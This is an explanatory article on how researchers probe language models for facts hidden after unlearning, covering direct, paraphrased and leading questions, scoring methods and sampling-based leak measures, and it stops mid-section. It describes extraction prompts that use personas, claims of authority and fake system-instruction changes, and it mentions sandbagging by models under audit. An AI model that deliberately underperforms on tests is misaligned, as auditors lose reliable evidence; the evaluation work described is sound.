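# Direct, Paraphrased and Leading Questions as Tests for Hidden Factual Knowledge in Language Models

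## How a language model can hold a fact it does not state

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) as well as it can. Much of that writing states facts, and the weights come to hold many of them. But a model may answer a plain question about a person wrongly, or not at all, even though its weights contain the answer. Researchers call this hidden knowledge, and the easiest way to look for it is to ask again in other words or with some help.

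Take an invented botanist, Elin Varga, born in the Estonian city of Tartu, and a model whose training text included her biography. A tester can ask for her birthplace in three ways:

- A *direct question* is a plain request for the fact in the standard wording: "Where was Elin Varga born?"
- A *paraphrase* makes the same request in other words and adds no information about the answer: "Which city is Elin Varga's birthplace?"
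- A *leading context* is text, placed before or in the question, that points towards the answer without stating it: "Elin Varga's first paper thanked her Estonian schoolteachers. She was born in the city of"

The last prompt is deliberately incomplete, and whatever the model adds is its answer. The schoolteachers are the *cue*, the part of a leading context that hints at the answer. Each of the three kinds of question is a *mode*. An answer that reveals Tartu is a *leak*, and a model *passes* a test when it does not leak. These terms come from settings in which someone wants to remove the fact from the model.

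### Where the facts sit

Current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two parts each. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Earlier research located facts mainly in the MLPs, as pairs of keys and values, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines this idea precisely. The key is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the thing asked about, and each possible answer has its own vector. An MLP stores a fact if its output for the key scores higher against the right answer's vector than against any other answer's vector. The margin is the difference between the right answer's score and a competing answer's score.

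By this definition any positive margin counts as storage. Retrieval needs a larger margin, because attention delivers the key with some noise. When Garcia and colleagues put a fact-storing MLP into a small transformer, the MLP held all the facts as soon as the smallest margin rose above zero, but the transformer still got some answers wrong until the margin was well above zero. The setting was artificial, with made-up keys among junk tokens, but the result shows how a model can store a fact by a strict definition and still fail to state it.

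Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J retrieve facts for prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". First, the early MLP layers add attributes of the named entity to the representation of the name's last token. Attention then carries the relation ("is owned by") to the final position of the prompt, which uses it to extract the matching attribute, Apple, from the name's representation. The researchers found these steps by cutting attention links and measuring the probability of the predicted answer. Cutting the links from the name to the final position in the middle and upper layers lowered this probability by up to 60%, and cutting those from the remaining words lowered it by 35–45%.

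They looked only at prompts that the models completed correctly, so their findings describe successful recall, but they also suggest where recall can fail. The model has to retrieve Tartu among Elin Varga's attributes when it processes her name, and it has to use the rest of the question to select the birthplace. Rewording the question changes the second step, and adding context may change both.

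A language model can reproduce a fact from its training text and still fail to answer a question about it, which can mislead the person asking. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models only on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then trained the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Models trained on one biography per person could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions. Models trained on five biographies per person, with different wording and shuffled sentences, answered 96.6%.

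The two researchers found the reason with a probe, a small classifier that detects a chosen property from a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process text. When the model had been trained on only one biography per person, the probe could hardly detect a person's employer (2% accuracy) until the word just before the employer's name. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences and hardly at all to the person. A question that gives only the person's name therefore lacks the context the model needs to recall the employer. The model does produce the employer when prompted with the biography up to the employer's name, which is an extreme form of leading context.

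A correct answer is therefore much better evidence about whether a model holds a fact than a wrong or missing answer. If a model names the right town for an obscure botanist, its weights very probably hold the fact or something close to it. A wrong town may mean that the fact is absent or that the question failed to elicit it.

### Fill-in-the-blank prompts and the lower bound

This asymmetry entered the field with a test called LAMA, introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). The test turned facts into cloze sentences (sentences with a blank), such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right word first. Its largest part covered 41 relations from the database Wikidata, with one handwritten template for each. BERT-large, a strong model at the time, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of these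 facts and in its top ten for around 60%. Some alternative templates did better and some did worse, and Petroni and colleagues concluded that the test measured a lower bound on what a model knows. They compared the model to a database that stores a relation as "works-for". A user who asks for "is-working-for" gets nothing, even if the database contains the fact.

If one template gives a lower bound on what a model knows, better templates should raise it. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) collected new templates from Wikipedia sentences and made others by translating existing ones into German and back. BERT's first guess for "DirectX is developed by" was Intel, but for "DirectX is created by" it correctly guessed Microsoft. Across the test, with no change to the model, the accuracy of the smaller BERT-base rose from 31.1% with the handwritten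 templates to 34.1% with the best single replacement for each relation, and to 39.6% with a weighted combination of many templates.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, raised the figure to 48.6% with prompts made of strings of numbers instead of words, tuned on other facts of the same kind. They then asked whether this was still a lower bound on what the model knows. It may not be, because the tuning facts can reveal which answers are likely, even though learning where Dante was born doesn't reveal where John Donne was. In Wikidata's "native language" relation, 60% of the answers are French, and the maker of a Chevrolet Impala can be guessed from its name. A simple word-counting classifier, fitted to the tuning data without a language model, got 24.6% of LAMA right. The tuned prompts even drew some correct answers from a network with random weights, which holds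 no facts.

Zhong and colleagues split the test facts into two sets. The easy set holds the 10,546 facts that a model without prior knowledge could predict from the tuning data, and the hard set holds the other 23,493. The tuned prompts raised accuracy from 41.5% to 75.6% on the easy set and from 24.3% to 33.0% on the hard set. The gain on the hard set is better evidence that the handwritten templates had missed stored facts, though they concede that some hard facts may also be predictable in ways they did not find.

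A prompt can therefore supply part of the answer, and when it does, a correct reply no longer proves that the model stored the fact. Nobody tuned the Varga prompt on a database, but its cue has a similar effect. "Estonian" narrows the likely cities to a handful, and a model that stored nothing about Varga might well say Tartu. Testers need a *reference model*, a comparable model that never saw the facts, to show what can be guessed without them. The random network was a crude reference model.

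### Knowledge as ranking

All these tests judge a model by the answer it puts first. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, propose a definition that takes in the alternatives as well. Collect plausible answers to a question, sort them into correct and incorrect, and form every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. Let a scoring method S give each answer a number. The model's knowledge for that question, relative to S, is then

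K = (pairs in which S is higher for the correct answer) ÷ (all pairs)

K is 1 when every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. The score for a fact as a whole is the average of K over all the ways of phrasing the question.

The knowledge score K depends on the scoring method S. An external method may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to its output tokens, such as the probability of producing the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal method may also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by more than chance would produce.

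One question in the study is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The study shows six candidate answers scored with the model Gemma 2. Two are correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four are incorrect, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's probability of producing each answer ranks the correct one higher in three of the eight pairs, so K, the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, is 0.375. The probability of "True" ranks five pairs correctly, and a probe on the activations ranks all eight correctly. Yet the model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, so the researchers had to add that answer to the list.

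The full study used about 1,700 questions on four relations that are hard to guess (spouse, manufacturer, record label and author) and three models with seven to nine billion weights. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, added the true one if it was missing, and had another language model grade them all. They trained the probe on questions about other people and things so that it could not learn the test facts in training. The probe beat the best external method for every model and every relation. The relative gap averaged 40%, with 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. In a smaller run on the larger Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it.

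Much of the knowledge that a probe seems to uncover can already be present in the model's output probabilities. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes a small model that was asked whether conclusions followed from premises. It answered yes all 1,200 times, though half did not follow. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly, but the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" separated them nearly as well. The scores were biased towards "yes", and moving a single threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The paper tested logic and mazes, not recall of facts. Its concern also applies less to *Inside-Out*, which compares its probe with output probabilities and ranks answers, so a constant bias cancels out.

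A probe may pick up which answers look plausible in general, rather than what this particular model has stored. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests for this by training one classifier on a model's own activations and another on those of a different model. On factual questions where the models disagreed, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5%. So some of the signal is specific to the individual model, but perhaps not much.

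The definition averages over phrasings of a question, but Gekhman and colleagues used only one phrasing per question to save computing. Their result therefore does not show how many of the hidden facts the model would have stated if given a second wording or a sentence of context. Paraphrases and leading contexts can test this without access to the model's activations.

### How facts become hidden, and who looks for them

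Nobody had tried to hide these facts in the models that *Inside-Out* tested. Recall sometimes fails without any intervention, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that it fails often even in much larger models. Other facts are hidden by an intervention, such as *unlearning*, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The facts or texts to be removed form the *forget set*. Another intervention is training a model to refuse certain questions or deny the facts. In both cases, the model before the intervention is the *original model* and the model under test is the *treated model*.

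An intervention of either kind can lead to *suppression*, which keeps a fact in the weights but blocks its expression, or *removal*, which takes the fact out of the weights. Suppose a developer unlearns Elin Varga's biography and the treated model replies to the direct question that it has no information about her. Either state could produce this reply. After removal, her name no longer activates anything related to Tartu. After suppression, it may still do so in the middle layers, with only the later steps to the output blocked.

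The difference between removing a fact from a model and suppressing it has legal and safety consequences. Privacy law in many countries gives people a right to have personal data erased, and a developer who claims to have erased it needs some evidence that a differently worded question will not bring it out again. Publishers have a similar interest in copyrighted text. Gekhman and colleagues mention the risk that knowledge a model does not normally disclose will surface unexpectedly and expose sensitive information. Suppression gives little protection against the misuse of dangerous knowledge, such as help in making a weapon, because a person who wants the answer is unlikely to stop at the first refusal.

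Auditors have a broader reason to test for hidden knowledge, since they want to find out what a model contains before others rely on it. *Sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, would make their results unreliable, and *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) treats reading concealed knowledge as part of that problem. Their task is also harder than a developer's, because a developer checking an unlearning method has the forget set and the original model for comparison, while an outside auditor may have neither and has to guess which facts to ask about.

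## Direct questions and how their answers are scored

A developer who has both the forget set and the original model can start with the simplest test, which is to ask the treated model for each fact in plain words and check whether it still gives the answer. Checking is hard because a person or an automated grader has to decide whether each of hundreds of free-form replies reveals the fact.

### Building the question

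The tester starts from one atomic fact, a statement such as "Elin Varga was born in Tartu" that does not break down into smaller claims. "Her Estonian childhood shaped her interest in mosses" combines several claims, and a model that has learned nothing about her could get part of it right.

The fact then becomes a question with one short answer. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, used a language model to discard questions with several acceptable answers. They discarded "Name a country associated with this person" but kept a question about the continent where Louis Joseph held citizenship. Yes-or-no questions are a poor choice because random guessing gets half of them right. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, avoided them when collecting a new set of little-known facts.

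The question must not contain the answer. When Qian and colleagues had a model write the question about Louis Joseph, they told it not to mention France, the country that links him to Europe. It is harder to avoid giving away the answer when the person's name contains it. One widely used test includes an invented author, born in Kuwait City, called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, whose surname is Arabic for "the Kuwaiti".

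The tester then puts the question to the original model. If the original model cannot answer it, a failure by the treated model means nothing, and original models fail more often than one might expect. In one experiment by Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, a small Llama model trained on 4,000 question-and-answer pairs gave the right answer to only 34.3% of the 400 questions chosen for forgetting. Testers can drop the questions that the original model misses or, as Qian and colleagues do, report the treated model's accuracy relative to the original's:

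share kept = (accuracy of the treated model) ÷ (accuracy of the original model)

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), one of the unlearning methods tested, penalises a model for giving forget-set answers a high probability compared with the original model. On plain questions, a Llama model with eight billion weights kept about 28% of its accuracy after NPO. This ratio does not correct for lucky guesses, but a reference model can be used to make that correction.

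Finally, the treated model gets the same question with the same settings. A tester can also use a cloze, as LAMA did, such as "Elin Varga was born in the city of ___". Both forms count as direct if they add nothing about the answer. A cloze is easy to score because the next word should be the answer, and it suits models trained only to continue text. But it also resembles the text from which the model learned the fact, and it leaves little room for a refusal. A question is closer to what people type into a chatbot, and the reply may be a word, a paragraph or a refusal. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) presents a software toolkit that supports both forms, using completions mainly to test verbatim reproduction and questions to test factual knowledge. The toolkit also puts each question in the model's input format.

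### TOFU's invented authors

A tester rarely knows where or how often a fact about a real person appeared in a model's training data. *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning; Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using invented people. According to *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025), it has become the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. In a first attempt, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "tides". The researchers therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and supplied words for the book titles. They then trained existing models on the 4,000 pairs. The models should unlearn a forget set of 2, 10 or 20 authors but still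 know the others, which form the retain set. Questions about real authors and general facts test whether unlearning has damaged other knowledge.

Using invented facts has two advantages. Researchers know that the model learned each fact only from this training. They can also train a reference model on the retain set alone with little compute, which would take a prohibitive amount if the facts were scattered through a full training corpus. However, the test is somewhat less realistic, because a fact learned in a short, late round of training may be stored differently from one learned during the main training.

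TOFU's main measure, *Forget Quality*, uses this reference model. It starts from a *Truth Ratio* for each question:

R = (average probability of five wrong answers) ÷ (probability of the right answer, reworded)

Each probability is adjusted for the length of the answer. The wrong answers keep the sentence and change the fact, for example "Romance" for "Historical Fiction". The right answer is reworded because training on one exact sentence makes that sentence unusually probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the reworded Tartu sentence a probability of 0.5 and the five other cities 0.1 on average. R is then 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the model gives Tartu a much higher probability than the other cities. R would be nearer 1 for a model that had no information about Varga.

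Forget Quality compares the treated model's ratios with the reference model's over the whole forget set. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which converts the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A low p-value shows that the treated model still differs from one that was never trained on the facts, and a high one means that the test did not detect a difference. Maini and colleagues tried four simple unlearning methods. On the smallest forget set, none reached a p-value of 0.05, and on larger sets, the models that scored well had become unusable.

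A high p-value may only mean that the test had too little data to detect a difference. Under Maini and colleagues' formula, two sets of 400 ratios count as different at the 0.05 level once the largest gap exceeds about 0.10. For the smallest forget set, which has only 40 questions, the gap must exceed about 0.30. Maini and colleagues also warn that a model reduced to gibberish can score well, because it gives right and wrong answers equally tiny probabilities, so they report Forget Quality alongside a measure of general usefulness.

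### Scoring the reply

Forget Quality uses the probabilities a model assigns to prewritten sentences, not the text the model generates. A tester has to score actual replies to find out whether a user would learn the fact.

The simplest score is a string match, which counts a leak if the reference answer appears in the reply. It takes little compute and is easy to reproduce. But if the reference answer is "Tartu", a string match misses the leak when a model answers "Dorpat", the city's German name, and wrongly counts a leak when a model answers "not Tartu but Narva". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of the Federal Bureau of Investigation, which a model may also write as "FBI", "the FBI" or "F.B.I.".

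Word overlap is more forgiving. The usual version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that the reply and the reference share in the same order. Its recall form divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference. This works well when the reference is a keyword or two, but TOFU's answers are whole sentences, and most of the words in them don't state the fact. One reference reads "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". Reisizadeh and colleagues show a reply with the same opening that ends in "fantasy". It scores 0.8 because it shares eight of the ten words, although the only informative words are wrong.

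Setting a cut-off score does not help much. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that earlier work counted a reply as correct if its ROUGE-L score exceeded 0.3, and that a suitable threshold may vary by model and dataset. That threshold would be too low for TOFU, where Maini and colleagues measured an average ROUGE score of 0.36 for Llama-2-7B before it was trained on the invented authors and 0.98 afterwards.

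A second language model can act as judge, using the question and the reference answer to decide whether the reply gives the fact. A judge can accept "title game" for "championship game" and reject a sentence that is right except for the year. *ListQA* (2026) found that judges and word overlap diverge in these two kinds of case. Singh and colleagues compared both scores with human judgements on 360 queries. ROUGE-L agreed poorly with the humans, while their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash answering only yes or no, agreed almost perfectly. On another benchmark, switching to the judge changed the ranking of the unlearning methods. Reisizadeh and colleagues also used a similar method that takes less compute, a classifier trained to decide whether one text implies another. It correctly gave the "fantasy" reply a zero.

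The probability a model gives the right answer can reveal knowledge that its reply does not. Maini and colleagues point out that a model may start to answer wrongly while the right answer remains as probable as before, which they call an "illusion of forgetting". But the probability is hard to interpret on its own, because a sentence can be improbable due to its wording, and two models trained without the facts can give the same answer different probabilities if their training began from different random starting points. Comparing the right answer with wrong ones, as the Truth Ratio does, partly solves this problem. Such rankings are discussed further in the section on passing direct questions and failing leading ones.

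Dorna and colleagues measured how well several of these scores detect knowledge. They trained 30 small models on the TOFU facts in varied formats and 30 on similar data without them. For each score, they computed the chance that a randomly chosen model with the facts would score higher than one without, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. ROUGE reached 0.79, the probability of the answer 0.82 and their version of the Truth Ratio 0.95. They did not include a judge. The result favours the Truth Ratio for deciding whether a model as a whole has seen the facts, but it doesn't show which facts a user could get out of the model.

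### Recording replies that do not leak

A reply that doesn't leak the fact may be a wrong answer, a refusal, an "I don't know" or nonsense. All of these count as passes here, but they are different results. Asked for Varga's birthplace, a model might answer "Riga", say it has no information, or produce a string of broken words. It might also answer "somewhere in Estonia", which reveals part of the fact and needs its own label.

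The form of a model's reply often depends more on the unlearning method than on what knowledge remains in the weights. *TOFU* includes a method that trains the model to answer forget-set questions with one of 100 versions of "I don't know", and Singh and colleagues train their model to answer "No idea". A refusal from these models therefore shows only that the training worked. Other methods push the model away from the right answer without training it to give a different one, which can produce random text.

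Declining to answer also differs from what a model does when it has never met the fact. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked for the name of an invented author born in Tel Aviv in 1930. The right answer was Moshe Ben-David, but a model retrained without the forget set answered "Amos Golan". Models commonly give confident wrong answers like this when they lack a fact, and a model that declines to answer only about certain people may draw attention to them.

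Multiple-choice tests can hide this difference. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with four options per question. A model treated with NPO scored 26% on its biology questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, which looks like clean forgetting. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it 94.2% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the original model. The NPO model's free-form replies were often gibberish, so it had lost more than the hazardous facts.

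A tester should include refusals in the total when computing the leak rate. If 6 replies in 100 leak and 40 are refusals, the leak rate is 6%. Dividing by the 60 attempted answers gives 10%, which measures how often the model is right when it tries. The tester should report the refusal rate alongside the leak rate, since a later prompt may turn a refusal into an answer.

### One best guess or many samples

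Most unlearning tests use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always adds the most probable next token, so the same question always gets the same reply. Deployed systems usually *sample*, drawing each token at random according to its probability. The temperature setting flattens or sharpens the probabilities, and the top-p setting restricts the choice to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

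Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) argued in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that greedy decoding misses most of a model's output distribution and so misjudges what the model can do. An answer may no longer be the most likely one but still be a close second. Reisizadeh and colleagues give the example of a driving test fee of £45.50. The first digit had a probability of only 0.18 after the pound sign, so greedy decoding would probably not have chosen it. Once sampling had produced the beginning of the price, the probability of each correct next digit rose, reaching 0.86 for the last.

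Their measure, *leak@k*, is the expected score of the most revealing reply among k samples:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

Each S is the score of one reply, from 0 (no leak) to 1 (full leak), computed with any of the scoring methods above. E is the average over random draws. If S is always 0 or 1, leak@k is the probability that at least one of the k replies leaks.

Reisizadeh and colleagues estimated it by drawing 200 replies per question and averaging over all the ways to pick k of them. For 0-or-1 scores with c leaks among the 200 replies, the estimate for that question is

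1 − C(200 − c, k) ÷ C(200, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A single leaking reply in 200 gives k ÷ 200, which is only 0.005 for one sample but 0.64 for 128. The averages across samples are much less sensitive. For a model treated with NPO, 19% of the TOFU questions leaked under greedy decoding, and the average leak rate under sampling was 20.5%. The small change hid two larger ones. Questions that had been safe now leaked in about 11% of samples, and those that had leaked every time did so in only 62%.

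Allowing many tries also makes a correct answer by luck more likely. If a model that lacks the relevant knowledge has a 5% chance of guessing the answer on each try, its chance of at least one hit in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. In 128 tries it is above 99%. On a four-option question, random picks would include the right option within ten tries 94% of the time.

The table gives leak@k on TOFU for 400 questions about 20 forgotten authors. Replies were sampled with temperature and top-p both at 1, and the text-implication classifier scored them. GradDiff raises the training error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. RULE, the new method from the same paper, samples replies from the model during unlearning and trains against those that leak.

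| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

The retrained model never saw these authors, yet within 128 samples it produced the right answer to 62% of the questions. Some of TOFU's questions ask for an author's gender or genre, which are often easy to guess. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget, but for TOFU the table supports a weaker claim. GradDiff and NPO leak more than the retrained model at every number of samples, which is evidence of remaining knowledge. BLUR-NPO leaks less, so the rise in its leakage with more samples doesn't show that it kept any knowledge.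 RULE stays so far below the retrained model that it must be avoiding even answers that a model without the knowledge would guess by chance. A product may benefit from this, although a model that never saw the data would not behave this way.

MUSE-News has 100 questions about BBC articles with keyword answers, scored by ROUGE recall. When the number of samples increased from 1 to 128, recall rose from 0.23 to 0.94 for the NPO model and from 0.38 to 0.97 for the original model. Guessing plays a part here too. The answer to one question was 669, the number that would replace 666 on a bus route to Hel in Poland, and the retrained model also produced it within 64 samples.

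On WMDP, the model trained with RMU, which scrambles internal activations for the forget set, leaked more as the number of samples grew. The NPO model stayed at 26% whatever the settings, because it almost never varied its choice. Scoring only the chosen option was also too lenient, since an RMU model could pick a wrong option but include correct information in its explanation.

Top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. On TOFU, leakage barely grew with the number of samples when top-p was 0.2, even at a high temperature, but grew clearly when top-p was 1, even at a low temperature. It is therefore hard to compare leak rates without knowing their decoding settings and number of samples.

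### High Forget Quality and leaking answers

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues compared Forget Quality with what models write when pressed. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, then used each of four methods to make it forget two authors, who account for 40 questions. On the unmodified benchmark, Forget Quality was 0.919 for NPO, 0.999 for SimNPO (a simplified NPO), 0.919 for AltPO (which also rewards plausible alternative answers) and 0.765 for RMU.

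A separate language model then rewrote each question in eight styles. Some added a pretext, such as a persona, a claim of authority or a fake change to the system's instructions. Others turned the question into a hypothetical, a multiple-choice question or a text to complete. If an attempt failed, the rewriting model tried again. A judge model trained on TOFU gave each reply a leakage score from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. NPO leaked in 72.8% of cases, SimNPO in 74.7%, AltPO in 75.3% and RMU in 84.3%, compared with 87.5% for the original model.

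The style that Gupta and colleagues call "direct", one of eight, is close to a direct question because it asks for the fact and adds little more than a request to answer fully. It leaked in 77.5% to 82.5% of cases, about as often as the persona version (75% to 87.5%) and somewhat less often than the claims of authority and the pretended system changes (82.5% to 90%). Multiple choice leaked least for all four methods, at 45% to 70%, and completion ranged from 72.5% for NPO to 95% for RMU. So the gap between high Forget Quality and heavy leakage cannot come mainly from the staging. Much of it probably comes from the repeated attempts and from using a judge to read replies instead of a statistical comparison of probabilities.

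The judge's scores correlated strongly with ROUGE-L across all 1,280 replies (r = 0.924), which Gupta and colleagues take as support for the judge. In 27 cases, however, the judge gave a score above 0.6 although ROUGE-L was below 0.4. These could be correct answers worded differently, which a judge is meant to recognize, or they could be the judge's mistakes, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. One of the researchers therefore read ten replies without seeing the scores and agreed with the judge on seven.

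In the first of the three errors, the judge gave 0.739 to a reply that listed an author's parents as an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer. In the second, it gave 0.213, just above the threshold, to a reply that put an author in the wrong genre. In the third, it gave 0.190 to a reply that stated the fact correctly but followed it with a long string of repetitive disclaimers. Word-overlap scores can also be too high for a wrong fact in a familiar sentence and too low for a correct one buried in padding. Because ordinary wrong answers score near 0.2, the threshold probably inflates the leak rates. Gupta and colleagues give no leak rate for a model that wasn't trained on the authors, and their main example of recovered knowledge is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace.

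Some leaks are nevertheless beyond doubt. NPO and AltPO models each repeated a long reference sentence about an author's work word for word, which no model could do by guessing. Both methods had a Forget Quality of 0.919.

Word overlap can also miss correct answers. The same researchers translated the 40 questions into seven languages and counted a leak when ROUGE-L exceeded 0.3. They found a leak rate of only 2.95%, with no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. If the models replied in the language of the question and the references were in English, a correct answer in another script would have scored zero. The low rate may therefore be due as much to the scoring as to the models' forgetting.

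## Paraphrased questions

Suppose that after unlearning, a model no longer names Tartu when asked "Where was Elin Varga born?" Unlearning may have changed the model's information about Varga, or it may only have taught the model to avoid that word after that question. A paraphrase helps distinguish these cases because it asks for the same fact in words that were not used in unlearning. If the model misses the direct question but answers the paraphrase correctly, it still has the fact, and unlearning only changed how it responds to the original wording.

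Passing both tests is weaker evidence that the fact is gone. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) compared eight ways of making Llama 3 forget facts from Wikidata. One of them, in-context unlearning, leaves the weights unchanged and adds an instruction to the prompt, such as "You do not know the answer to this question." The model's replies then had no words in common with the right answers to direct questions and almost none with the right answers to paraphrased ones, although every fact was still in the weights. A paraphrase test can therefore detect unlearning that is too narrow, but it can't show that a fact has been removed.

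### Why a change of words can matter

A person who knows where Varga was born can usually answer the question in any wording. Language models sometimes can't, because of how they learned the fact. Using invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li showed that models retrieve a fact more easily when the training text varies, and in some other runs they tested wording and sentence order separately. With a single biography per person, accuracy was about 10%. It rose to 41% with five wordings in a fixed sentence order, and to 70% with one wording in five random sentence orders.

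The effect of order fits their finding that a model may link a fact to the preceding sentences rather than to the person. The birth date always came right after the name, and its accuracy reached 33% even with a single biography.

Longer training did not help. The two researchers gave one model 1,350 passes over the biographies and tried many settings for the later training on questions. The model answered questions about the people in that later training but still failed on questions about everyone else. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training did help, raising accuracy on the other half to 86.6% with only one biography per person. Including varied biographies of some people also raised accuracy for the rest.

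Facts about famous people appear online in many wordings, so a model can probably recall them from many different questions, and unlearning has to prevent recall from all of those questions. But a model usually learns each of TOFU's invented facts from a single question and answer, so it may fail a paraphrase even before unlearning. This effect may be smaller than in the biographies, because TOFU starts from models already trained on a great deal of ordinary text.

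### From new words to a new language

The table orders rewordings by how much they differ from the standard question, which here is "Where was Elin Varga born?"

| Change | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Other words | "What is Elin Varga's place of birth?" | A new word narrows the answer |
| Other syntax | "Elin Varga's place of birth was where?" | Odd phrasing confuses the model |
| Another name | "Where was E. M. Varga born?" | The name fits several people |
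| A description | "Where was the author of *A Key to Northern Mosses* born?" | The description contains a hint |
| Another language | "¿Dónde nació Elin Varga?" | The scoring misses a correct reply |

A reworded question is no longer a paraphrase if the new wording gives information about the answer. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its test prompts with an invented person, Avery Collins, who works at Northbridge University. "At which institution is Avery Collins employed?" adds very little information to "Where does Avery Collins work?" But another prompt, labeled indirect, is "Which university is associated with Avery Collins's employment?" This gives away one of the two words in the answer, so the question is mildly leading.

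Descriptions are more likely than other rewordings to hint at the answer, because they consist of further facts about the person. "The botanist who mapped the mosses of Saaremaa" links Varga to an Estonian island, which gives the same kind of hint as the Estonian schoolteachers in the leading context. Even a translation can hint at the answer, since asking about her in Estonian suggests that she might come from Estonia.

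Researchers can test a paraphrase on a reference model that has no information about Varga. If the model does better on the paraphrase than on the direct question, the new wording probably contains a hint.

Some studies group paraphrases with questions that reverse the fact, such as "Which botanist was born in Tartu?" This question gives the birthplace and asks for the person, so it tests whether the model can recall the fact in the other direction. Reversed questions are not direct, paraphrased or leading, and they need their own column in the results. The same applies to questions that require the model to combine several facts, which a later section covers.

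### Making and checking the variants

A tester can generate paraphrases with templates or with a language model. Khan and colleagues wrote templates for each kind of relation and filled in the names. Their program deleted prompts that had empty slots, gave away the answer, repeated another prompt or did not suit the relation. They saved the remaining prompts and used the same set for every method, so that differences in the questions could not explain differences between methods.

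Dahal and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write two paraphrases of each fact, along with direct, reversed and multi-step questions. They told it that the expected answer must be the only correct and natural one and must not appear in the question. A filter then checked for ambiguity and for the answer's exact text. If the answer were "Northbridge University", a filter like this would catch the full name in a question but would probably miss "university" alone, so a person should read a sample of the questions.

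Next, the tester asks the original model every variant and drops any it can't answer, as with direct questions. Dahal and colleagues did this for all their question types. Their final set has 180 direct questions and 305 paraphrases, plus a fill-in-the-blank version of each type.

The variants must also be kept out of the unlearning data, because a model trained on them may only have learned to avoid a few more wordings. Dahal and colleagues trained only on direct questions and kept everything else for testing.

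Even when the variants are held back, researchers who write both the method and its test may design the method with their own kinds of question in mind. Khan and colleagues therefore had another language model, Qwen2.5-3B, write four free-form questions per fact for a second test. They gave it the original question and answer but none of the templates, and none of its questions matched a template exactly. Because it had the answer, some of its questions may contain hints, which would make them leading contexts.

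### Leak rates by type of question

The table shows how much of the right answer Llama 3 gave for each kind of question in Dahal and colleagues' test, measured by ROUGE-L recall. The paper reports one minus this value. The answers are short names and phrases, so word overlap misleads less here than with TOFU's full sentences. Gradient ascent raises the training error on the forget set. AlphaEdit and WISE are model-editing methods developed to change single facts. NEDS, the paper's own method, combines NPO with training that preserves the answers to closely related questions.

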